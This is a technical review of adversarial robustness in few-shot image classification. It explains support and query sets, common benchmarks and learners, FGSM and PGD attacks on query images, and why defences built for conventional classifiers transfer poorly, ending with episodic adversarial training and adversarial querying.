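# Adversarial robustness in few-shot image classification

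## Few-shot classification and the attacker who alters only the query image

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into classes with only a few labelled examples, usually one to five per class. A conventional classifier learns each class from hundreds or thousands of labelled images, but for some classes nobody has that many. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of rare animal species, which are hard to observe. Few-shot methods first train a network on other classes, where labels are plentiful, and then adapt it to the new ones.

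Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them by amounts too small for a person to notice. Research on it began with conventional classifiers, and the standard defences rely on large training sets. The few-shot problem is harder because the classifier learns a class from only five images and must then recognise a sixth that an attacker has altered.

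### A task with 25 labelled images

Suppose a wildlife inspector has five reference photographs of each of five protected parrot species and wants to find those species in photographs from online sale listings. This is a 5-way 5-shot task, with five classes (the "ways") and five labelled images per class (the "shots"). The 25 reference photographs form the *support set*. The listing photographs are the *query images*, and the classifier must assign each one to one of the five species. In the standard task, every query image belongs to one of the classes, so there is no "none of these" answer. In general, an N-way K-shot task has N times K support images, and random guessing gets 1 query in N right, which is 20% here.

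Twenty-five images are far too few to train a deep network. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, point out that a model retrained on so little data would overfit badly, meaning that it would fit those photographs and do poorly on any others. So the network does most of its learning on *base classes*, such as dogs, lorries and teapots, with hundreds of labelled images each. Some papers call this data the auxiliary set. The parrots are *novel classes*, and none of them may appear among the base classes. Conventional benchmarks test a model on new images from the classes it was trained on, whereas in few-shot learning the classes are new as well. The labelled and unlabelled images share these new classes only within a single task.

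There are two common ways to use the base classes. One is to train an ordinary classifier on all of them at once and keep its internal layers for later use. The other is to train on simulated few-shot tasks, called *episodes*. Each episode uses a few randomly chosen base classes, with a few support images from each and more images from the same classes as queries. The learner adapts to the support images and classifies the queries, and training then updates the network to reduce the query loss after adaptation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Local Descriptor based Image-to-Class Measure for Few-shot Learning*, trained one learner on 300,000 episodes, with 75 query images in each 5-way 1-shot episode.

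Training episodes often work better when they don't match the final test exactly. Snell and colleagues put 20 classes in each training episode to prepare for 5-way 5-shot tests, and suspected that the harder task forces finer distinctions between classes. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, trained with 15 support images per class on one benchmark, although the tests provided only one or five.

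### miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS

Two datasets recur in this field, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. miniImageNet has 100 classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet, with 600 colour images per class at 84 × 84 pixels. The usual split has 64 base classes, 16 validation classes for choosing settings, and 20 novel classes for testing. CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced, splits the 100 classes of the older dataset CIFAR-100 in the same proportions, with 600 images per class at 32 × 32 pixels. They wanted a benchmark that was faster to train on than miniImageNet and harder than Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters on which several methods already scored above 98% in 5-way tasks.

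Researchers test a model on many random tasks, each using five of the 20 novel classes (15,504 combinations are possible), and report its average accuracy. Bertinetto and colleagues averaged over 10,000 tasks. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, classified 150,000 images for each result, which brings the standard error below 0.13 percentage points.

Both datasets split their classes at random, however, so a novel class can closely resemble a base class. FC100 uses the same CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-FS but keeps each group of related classes on one side of the split. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, Lee and colleagues' learner scored 84.2% on CIFAR-FS and 55.5% on FC100. The two benchmarks have nearly the same number of base classes (64 and 60), so most of the gap presumably comes from how closely the novel classes resemble the base classes.

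### Five learners

Most few-shot learners have two parts. The *backbone* is a deep network that turns an image into features, usually a single vector of numbers. The *head* is a small classifier that works on those features, and the learner fits a new one to the support set for each task.

ProtoNet, the prototypical network of Snell and colleagues, has the simplest head. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images, and the average is the class's prototype:

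$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i)$$

where $f$ is the backbone and $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the support images of class $k$. A query image takes the label of the nearest prototype. With squared Euclidean distance this amounts to a linear classifier, because the squared length of the query's own feature vector is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat, and it lies halfway between their prototypes.

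R2-D2, from Bertinetto and colleagues, uses ridge regression. It stacks the support features as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as the rows of a matrix $Y$ (a 1 in the column of the right class, 0 elsewhere), then looks for weights $W$ that make $XW$ close to $Y$ without growing large. The answer comes from a formula, with no iteration:

$$W = X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The matrix to invert has one row per support image, so it is 5 × 5 in a 5-way 1-shot task. The textbook formula would need to invert a 72,576 × 72,576 matrix for the paper's miniImageNet features. The smaller matrix makes the head fast enough to solve again in every training episode, with gradients running through the solution back into the backbone.

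MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, uses a support vector machine (SVM) as its head. Training an SVM means finding weights that score each support image higher for its own class than for any other by a fixed margin, with a penalty for any shortfall. The solution has no closed formula, but the problem is convex and has a single best solution, so gradients can again pass through it. The SVM's advantage over ProtoNet depends on the backbone. With 16,000 features from a 12-layer network, the SVM scored 78.6% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet against 75.6% for ProtoNet, but with 1,600 features from a four-layer network, ProtoNet did slightly better.

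MAML works differently, because it adapts the whole network. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, take one or more gradient steps on the support set $S$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_S(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $L_S$ is the loss on the support images and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training searches for a starting point $\theta$ from which such steps lead to a low loss on the query images. That requires a gradient through a gradient, which is expensive. It also means that the backbone changes from task to task, while in ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet it stays frozen once training on the base classes is over.

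The last of the five, DN4 from Li and colleagues, represents each image by many local descriptors instead of a single vector. Its backbone turns an 84 × 84 image into a 21 × 21 grid of 441 descriptors, each describing one patch. The descriptors from all of a class's support images go into one pool, which has 2,205 entries in a 5-shot task. For every descriptor of the query image, DN4 finds the nearest neighbours in each class's pool. It then adds up the similarities for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. The motivation is that one can roughly piece together a new image from parts of several others, such as the beak from one photograph and the wing from another.

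### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers make "almost indistinguishable" precise by limiting how the image may be changed. They usually set an ℓ∞ budget, written ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, each red, green and blue value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image at once.

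The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), spends the whole budget in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss $L$ on the true label $y$. FGSM then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the attack's success to networks being too close to linear. In a linear function, the effects of thousands of tiny changes chosen to increase the loss add up. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

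Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

where α is now the step size within the image, and the projection Π pulls any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget. Goldblum and colleagues use 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so the attack has room to cross the permitted region and correct its course several times. PGD is the stronger attack because the loss surface bends, and a direction that looked harmful at the original image may stop being so halfway to the edge.

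PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, and the case for relying on it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Robust accuracy, the share of query images that a classifier still gets right under attack, therefore depends on the attack used, and a weak attack gives a misleadingly high score.

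The same paper gives the standard formulation of *adversarial training*, the best-known defence, as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that keep the loss small even under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network and then updates the network on the altered images. A seven-step attack therefore adds seven gradient computations to every update. On CIFAR-10, a conventional ten-class benchmark, a network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. They also found that a network needs considerably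 more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images. This is a difficulty for few-shot learning, where several of the usual backbones have only four convolutional layers.

### What the attacker may see and change

Carrying all this over to a few-shot task requires a decision that does not come up in the same form for a conventional classifier, because there are now two sets of images an attacker might reach. Most of the work on robust few-shot learning assumes a *query-only attacker*. Let $A$ be the learner's adaptation procedure, so that $A(\theta, S)$ denotes the parameters after the learner has adapted to the support set $S$, and let $F$ be the resulting classifier. Given a query image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker tries to solve

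$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(F_{A(\theta, S)}(x+\delta),\, y\right)$$

while keeping the altered image within the valid range of pixel values. Any wrong label will do; the attacker has no particular one in mind. The support set appears in the formula, but δ does not touch it. Adaptation is over before the attack begins, and the attacker faces a finished classifier.

In the *white-box* case, which most evaluations use, the attacker knows everything about that classifier: the backbone, the adaptation procedure, the support images with their labels, and the adapted head. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the adversary can manipulate the query images but "doesn't have access to the support set", which, read literally, would rule out the white-box attack. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*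 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), writes the loss in both FGSM and PGD as $L(x, S, y)$, and computing the gradient of that loss requires knowing $S$. The assumption must therefore mean that the attacker can read the support set but cannot change it.

The attacker also knows the true label of the query image. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) notes that one might have expected a black-box attacker, since a few-shot classifier has no labels for its queries in advance, but that Goldblum and colleagues used the labels anyway. The assumption seems harmless, since a dealer who uploads a photograph of a protected parrot, for example, already knows its species.

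Li and colleagues take as a premise that the attacker cannot alter the support set. This is plausible because the support set is tiny and its owner usually puts it together. The inspector can take 25 photographs from a museum archive and store them safely before any listings come in, whereas any number of query images can arrive from strangers, some of whom want the classifier to fail. Face recognition at cash machines, one of the applications that Li and colleagues mention, can be similar, since a bank could photograph its customers under supervision, but anyone can walk up to the camera afterwards.

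Inspection alone does not justify assuming that the support set is unaltered. Someone looking through 25 images will catch a wrong label but may well miss a change of 8/255, since attackers choose such changes because people overlook them. The owner protects the support set by knowing where the images came from and keeping them safe since. An owner who collects them from the web or from users has no such protection, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that cuts accuracy sharply even when it reaches only a small part of the support set.

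### A worked example in two dimensions

To illustrate the problem facing a query-only attacker, suppose ProtoNet has two classes and a backbone that outputs two features. The prototype of class A's support images is at (0, 0), and the prototype of class B's is at (2, 0). The backbone maps a query image from class A to (0.8, 0).

The query's squared distance is 0.64 to prototype A and 1.44 to prototype B, so ProtoNet classifies it as A with a probability of about 69%. The decision boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 1, since points on that line are equally far from both prototypes. The query lies 0.2 to the left of it. If the attacker finds a pixel change that moves the query's features more than 0.2 to the right, such as to (1.05, 0), the probability of A drops to 45% and the prediction becomes B. Moving the features only up or down, by any distance, doesn't change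 the prediction. The attacker can't move the boundary, because it depends only on the prototypes, which are computed from support images the attacker can't alter.

The attack's success therefore depends on how far a permitted change in the pixels can move the features. As a rough estimate, if the first feature is linear in the pixel values near this image, the largest shift FGSM can produce is ε times the sum of the feature's absolute sensitivities to each pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a shift of 0.2 needs a sum of about 6.4, which is an average sensitivity of 0.0003 across the 21,168 pixel values. The attack can therefore succeed even when no single pixel has much effect on the feature.

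Robustness depends on the size of the attacker's shift relative to the query's distance from the boundary, so stretching the feature space does not help by itself. If the backbone multiplied every feature by ten, the query would lie 2 from the boundary instead of 0.2, but the attacker's shift would also be ten times larger. The backbone determines the shift, while the support set helps determine the distance for each task.

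Few-shot learners trained without any defence classify almost no attacked query images correctly. Goldblum and colleagues attacked ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, in 5-way 5-shot tasks. On miniImageNet, the attack reduced their accuracies from 70.2%, 73.0% and 78.1% respectively to 0.00%. On CIFAR-FS, their accuracies fell from between 79.7% and 84.1% to 0.00%. MAML's accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 60.3% to 0.03%. These scores are far below the 20% expected from guessing because the attacker pushes each image away from its correct class.

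MetaOptNet's score of zero is the most instructive because its SVM head, though built to leave a wide margin between classes, did not protect it from small changes to the query image. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a robust method for fitting the head is not enough if the backbone was trained without a defence. The toy example suggests that this is because the SVM's objective sets a margin for the support features but does not limit how far a change in the pixels can move the features of a query.

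## Why defences for ordinary image classifiers do not carry over directly

By 2019, researchers had built many defences for conventional classifiers. In *Defensive Few-shot Learning*, Li and colleagues give two reasons why these defences don't work for few-shot classifiers. First, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and a few-shot task supplies only one or five labelled images per class. Second, the network trains on one set of classes and is attacked on another, whereas conventional defences assume that training and test images come from the same distribution.

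Neither reason proves that borrowed defences must fail. But Goldblum and colleagues got poor results when they tried several in 2019 and 2020, sometimes for more mundane reasons than these two.

Few-shot classifiers do need some defence. ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet score 0.00% under PGD in both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks. DN4 kept a little more accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests, but against a much weaker attack, a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about a third of 8/255). That attack still cut DN4's accuracy from 70.39% to 8.65% on 5-shot miniImageNet, and from 37.55% to 0.93% on 1-shot CIFAR-100.

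### How much data robustness needs

The claim about data comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who proved it in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a deliberately simple model. The model has two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and an image is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\, \sigma^{2} I)$$

Images of class +1 scatter around a centre $\theta^*$, and images of class −1 around $-\theta^*$, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The centre has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. σ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, and $d^{1/4}$ is about 12 for an 84 × 84 colour image. A single pixel value can therefore contain far more noise than signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from thousands of pixel values.

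One labelled image is enough to learn to classify unaltered images accurately. The learner uses the image as its weights (with the sign flipped if the label is −1) and classifies a new image by the sign of its inner product with those weights. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this classifier misclassifies at most 1% of unaltered images. The signal contributes about $d$ to the inner product, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving a remainder of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is a small fraction of $d$ if the constant is small.

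An attacker's changes don't cancel, because moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training image, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the score falls by roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$, and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging $n$ training images shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so keeping the fall in the score below the signal requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

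The exact upper bound has the same form. Averaging gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

$$n \ge \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \\ c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 \end{cases}$$

The lower bound covers every possible learning algorithm. Suppose nature draws the centre at random from a standard normal distribution, and σ equals a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Then the expected robust error is at least $(1-1/d)/2$, which is practically a coin toss, whenever

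$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

The proof relies on the fact that a learner can estimate the centre only roughly from $n$ noisy images. If every coordinate of its best estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an image and stay within the budget. A learner that has seen only those $n$ images then cannot tell the two classes apart. The $\log d$ appears because ε must exceed the largest of $d$ random coordinates, which grows slowly with $d$.

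An 84 × 84 colour image has $d$ = 21,168, so √d is about 145 and √d/log d about 15. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-FS, they are about 55 and 7. With ε fixed, both bounds are therefore two to three times higher for the larger images, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy. These figures omit the constants, so they show how the bounds grow but not how many images to collect. Putting ε = 8/255 into $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ for the larger images gives about 0.14 images, which has no practical meaning. In the model, ε is also measured relative to class centres with coordinates of about 1, which is not the scale of pixel values.

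Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in real images. Their adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. When they trained on random subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

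However, the gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a single example is enough for robust accuracy too, because the classifier can round each value back to ±1 and erase the attack. A rounding layer also helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why an undefended MAML kept 82.28% accuracy under attack on 5-shot Omniglot, whose images are also black and white, but almost none on miniImageNet.

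Li and colleagues apply the theorem to the one or five support images per class. The argument is weaker here because the lower bound concerns a learner that starts from scratch. The centre is drawn at random with independent coordinates, so the learner can infer nothing about it from earlier data. A few-shot learner has already trained on the base classes (38,400 images in miniImageNet) and uses the support set only to fit a small head on its existing features. If small pixel changes barely move those features, five images might be enough. The theorem is a reason to expect trouble when a network must learn robustness from the support set alone, but it leaves open how much robustness a learner can reuse from the base classes.

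### Training on some classes and defending others

Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images from the training distribution. A conventional classifier is used on the same classes it was trained on, so its robustness in training is some evidence of robustness in use. This reasoning does not extend to the wildlife inspector's network, which was trained on attacked images of dogs and lorries but must classify parrots, a class it did not see in training. Li and colleagues conclude that a defence learned on the base classes is hard to transfer to new ones.

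Li and colleagues also expect the mismatch to harm particular defences. Adversarial logit pairing, a conventional method, penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. They consider this penalty too strict, because a network that satisfies it closely on the base classes may have overfitted to them. They propose a looser penalty, a symmetric measure of the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities.

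Their own results only partly support this. They trained DN4 on episodes with each penalty and attacked it with FGSM at 0.01. On 1-shot CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 21.68% with the strict penalty and 31.98% with the loose one. On 5-shot miniImageNet, it was 60.87% and 62.68% respectively. The strict penalty also did slightly better on miniImageNet than the standard asymmetric measure that two other conventional defences use (59.55%). If strictness were generally harmful with new classes, it should have reduced robust accuracy more on miniImageNet.

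Li and colleagues tested borrowing more directly, without episodic training. They trained an ordinary 64-class classifier on miniImageNet's base classes, with and without adversarial training, and then added DN4's nearest-neighbour head for 5-shot tasks. Against FGSM at 0.01, adversarial training raised accuracy on the novel classes from 21.54% to 38.19%, while clean accuracy fell from 57.74% to 52.12%. Much of the defence therefore carried over to classes the network had never seen.

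Li and colleagues treat the result as a failure because both accuracies are far below DN4's normal clean accuracy of 70.39%, but that figure is for a DN4 trained on episodes. Without episodes, DN4 reaches only 57.74% with no defence and no attack, so about 13 of the 18 points missing from clean accuracy have nothing to do with the defence. The experiment also does not measure how much robustness the network loses when the classes change. That would require the same network's robust accuracy on new images of the base classes. Whether training on episodes is a better defence than this kind of robust transfer is a separate dispute.

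### Attacking the support images during adaptation

The ordinary defence that would take the least work to adopt keeps training on the base classes unchanged and adds robustness at deployment. The inspector would take an ordinary pretrained network and adapt it to attacked versions of the 25 reference photographs. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with a MAML model that had been trained without a defence and that adapts all its layers. During adaptation, they attacked the support images with seven-step PGD and trained on the altered images.

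On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell by almost half, from 60.25% to 32.45%. The sample-size argument should hold best here, because the support set is the only source of robustness. MAML also takes just ten small adaptation steps per task in these experiments, while conventional adversarial training takes many thousands, so the network has little chance to change.

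A network that is already robust might make better use of attacked support images. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a MAML model trained on attacked query images, and adapting it to attacked support images left its robust accuracy almost unchanged. In a similar test, described in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) adversarially trained a backbone on the base classes, froze it, and fitted a linear head to attacked support images.

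| Learner | Task | Clean accuracy, unaltered → attacked support images | Robust accuracy, unaltered → attacked support images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended MAML | 1-shot miniImageNet | 45.04% → 33.18% | 0.03% → 0.20% |
| Undefended MAML | 5-shot miniImageNet | 60.25% → 32.45% | 0.03% → 1.55% |
| Undefended MAML | 5-shot Omniglot | 97.12% → 97.71% | 82.28% → 87.94% |
| MAML trained on attacked queries | 5-shot miniImageNet | 33.45% → 33.03% | 23.07% → 23.29% |
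| Linear head on a robust backbone | 1-shot miniImageNet | 42.63% → 42.00% | 19.56% → 18.83% |

Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that the linear head becomes biased towards the particular attacks on the support images. But the drop from 19.56% to 18.83% is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. When the attack on the support images used 20 steps rather than seven, robust accuracy was 19.01%. A safer interpretation is that attacking the support images takes extra computation without improving robust accuracy.

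Researchers working on MAML came to the same view. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2021) presents a robust variant, R-MAML, and examines whether MAML gains robustness best during adaptation or during training on the base classes. According to *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022), the R-MAML work showed that adaptation needs no adversarial loss.

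A recent counter-case used far more labelled images. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and attacked the labelled images throughout. On ImageNet with one image per class, this raised accuracy under PGD from 4.73% to 22.38% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.24% to 42.88%. With four images per class, accuracy under PGD rose from 5.12% to 45.07%, and clean accuracy fell by less than six points.

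ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the 1-shot version has 1,000 training images, compared with five in a 5-way 1-shot task. More images per class also helped, as Schmidt and colleagues' work would suggest. Going from four to sixteen images per class raised the defended model's clean accuracy by about one point, to 67.00%, and its robust accuracy by more than twelve points, to 57.56%. On a texture dataset with far fewer classes, training on one image per class raised robust accuracy only from 3.11% to 6.14%.

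These figures are not comparable with the results at 8/255. In some of Ghiasvand and colleagues' tests, the model does better against PGD than against FGSM (57.56% versus 54.71% with 16 shots), although PGD should be the stronger attack at the same budget. Still, the gain over the undefended CLIP is large. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) likewise treats adversarial fine-tuning as necessary for high robustness in ordinary transfer learning. It seems that attacking the adaptation images is a reasonable defence, but that five or 25 images are too few to support it.

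### Denoising the features or the image

Other conventional defences change the network's architecture. Feature denoising blocks smooth the feature maps inside a network, on the theory that an attack shows up there as noise. The blocks combine this smoothing with a small learned layer. Very large networks with these blocks had achieved the best robustness on ImageNet against attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

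Goldblum and colleagues inserted identical blocks at various depths in the small backbone of R2-D2. The starting model, already trained on attacked queries, had 57.87% clean and 31.52% robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet. The best placement, after the fourth layer, gave 57.68% and 31.14%. The blocks did not improve an existing defence in this small network, but the experiment did not test them in a large few-shot backbone.

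Pre-processing defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean each query image before classification. This would suit few-shot learning, since the owner could put the same cleaner in front of any learner for any task. DefenseGAN uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. It replaces the query with the most similar image the generator can produce, which assumes that the generator can't reproduce the attacker's changes. The super-resolution defence first removes noise with a wavelet filter, then uses a second network to restore fine detail.

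Goldblum and colleagues gave both methods an advantage that a real few-shot owner wouldn't have. They trained the generator and the super-resolution network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, including the novel classes of CIFAR-FS. They also replaced DefenseGAN's original generator with a stronger one, because the original couldn't represent even these small images well enough. The results for R2-D2 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS were still poor:

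| Defence for R2-D2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| Super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% |
| DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% |
| Training on attacked queries | 69.25% | 44.80% |

DefenseGAN lowers the learner's accuracy on unaltered images by about 48 points, and the attack lowers it by only another seven. The defence removes much of the attacker's perturbation, but also most of what distinguishes one class from another. Class mismatch can't explain this, since the generator was trained on the novel classes. It is odd that two such different methods have identical clean accuracy. This may be a copying error, in which case one of the two losses is unknown.

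### Newer generic defences

Diffusion models produce much better images than the older generators used in these tests. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the query image to mask the attacker's changes and then runs the diffusion model to recover a clean picture. The diffusion model's training does not depend on the classifier or the attack, so it can go in front of an existing classifier without retraining.

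No published work appears to have tested diffusion purification on standard few-shot tasks as of late 2026, and results from conventional classification give some reason for caution. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) cites later work reporting that DiffPure's first robustness figures were too high. According to *NADD* (2026), part of the weakness is that existing methods often add only a little noise so that the image stays recognisable, which limits their robustness against strong attacks. DefenseGAN had a similar difficulty, because cleaning an image thoroughly enough to remove the attack can also remove the object.

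Diffusion-based purification could work less well on new classes. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes a mismatch between what a classifier can recognise and what a diffusion model can generate. When an image is unlike the purifier's training data, purification is more likely to cause an error that the classifier alone could have avoided. A purifier trained on the base classes might therefore make a parrot look more like the birds in those classes. Training it on a much broader set of photographs could reduce the problem, but nobody seems to have measured this for few-shot learners.

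Defences with a mathematical guarantee need adapting too. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the resulting class probabilities to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. ProtoNet compares distances between feature vectors, which the standard guarantee wasn't designed for. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) adapts the guarantee to such learners. The adapted guarantee covers changes up to a certain Euclidean length, whereas the usual attack limits the change to each pixel value. Altering all 21,168 values of a miniImageNet picture by 8/255 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) produces a change of length about 4.6, so a guarantee against the usual attack would have to cover changes of that length.

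The nearest recent success with purification is *CLIPure* (Zhang et al., 2025), which cleans CLIP's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. One version needs no generative model. Zhang et al. report 72.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet without additional training, against 59.6% for the best earlier method. Their tests use zero-shot classification, in which CLIP receives the class names but no labelled images, so there is no support set and no head to fit.

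## The view that robustness must be trained on simulated few-shot tasks

An attacker targets a few-shot classifier only after it has adapted to a new support set. Ordinary adversarial training on the base classes omits this adaptation. It trains the network to resist attacks on one head, with 64 outputs for 64 known classes. The owner then replaces that head with one fitted to 25 photographs, but the training loss did not depend on how robust the new head would be.

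Supporters of *episodic adversarial training* think each training step should follow the same sequence as deployment, in which the learner adapts to a handful of clean support images and then classifies query images that an attacker has altered. They want the loss to depend on how well the learner classifies those altered images.

### ADML

The first attempt came from Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*. Their method, ADML, extends MAML, the learner that adapts its whole network to each task. ADML adapts twice from the same starting point θ, once on the clean support images $S$ and once on versions of them altered by FGSM, $S^{adv}$:

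$$\theta'_{c} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{S}(\theta), \qquad \theta'_{adv} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{S^{adv}}(\theta)$$

It then swaps the two kinds of image, updating θ to lower the loss of $\theta'_c$ on attacked queries and the loss of $\theta'_{adv}$ on clean queries. Yin and colleagues compare this to arm-wrestling, and hope to find a starting point from which the network can adapt to either kind of image and still do well on the other. Pairing clean support images with attacked queries reproduces the situation a query-only attacker creates. The reverse pairing prepares the network for altered support images, which such an attacker can't produce.

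A simpler method is to mix clean and attacked images in both the support set and the queries, then run MAML as usual. Yin and colleagues tried this on 5-shot miniImageNet, using FGSM with a budget of 2 (presumably out of 255). Accuracy on attacked queries was 36.65% for undefended MAML, 41.65% for the mixture and 57.03% for ADML. ADML's accuracy on clean queries was 59.38%, so the attack lowered it by just over two points.

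ADML did much worse in later tests. Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented it, attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255, and measured 18.49% robust accuracy. Their attack was stronger and its budget four times larger, but these differences don't fully explain the drop. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* used FGSM with Yin and colleagues' nominal budget of 2 and reports 41.96% for ADML and 7.36% for undefended MAML. Undefended MAML kept 36.65% in Yin and colleagues' own tests, so their attack was probably weaker than its budget suggests.

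### Adversarial querying, step by step

Goldblum and colleagues dropped the attacks on support images and attacked only the query images during training, to match an attacker who can alter only queries. Their method, *adversarial querying*, works with any few-shot learner whose adaptation procedure is differentiable, including ProtoNet, R2-D2, MetaOptNet and MAML.

A training step begins with an episode drawn from the base classes, for example five classes that include spaniels and teapots. The learner fits itself to the clean support images, just as it would at deployment. PGD then alters each query image to raise the loss of the fitted classifier. Finally, the gradient of the loss on the altered queries travels back through the whole computation, including the fitting, and updates the backbone. Over many episodes this approximately solves

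$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(F_{A(\theta, S)}(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the problem a query-only attacker solves. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the classifier under attack, $F_{A(\theta,S)}$, changes with every support set, and the average is over random tasks as well as random images.

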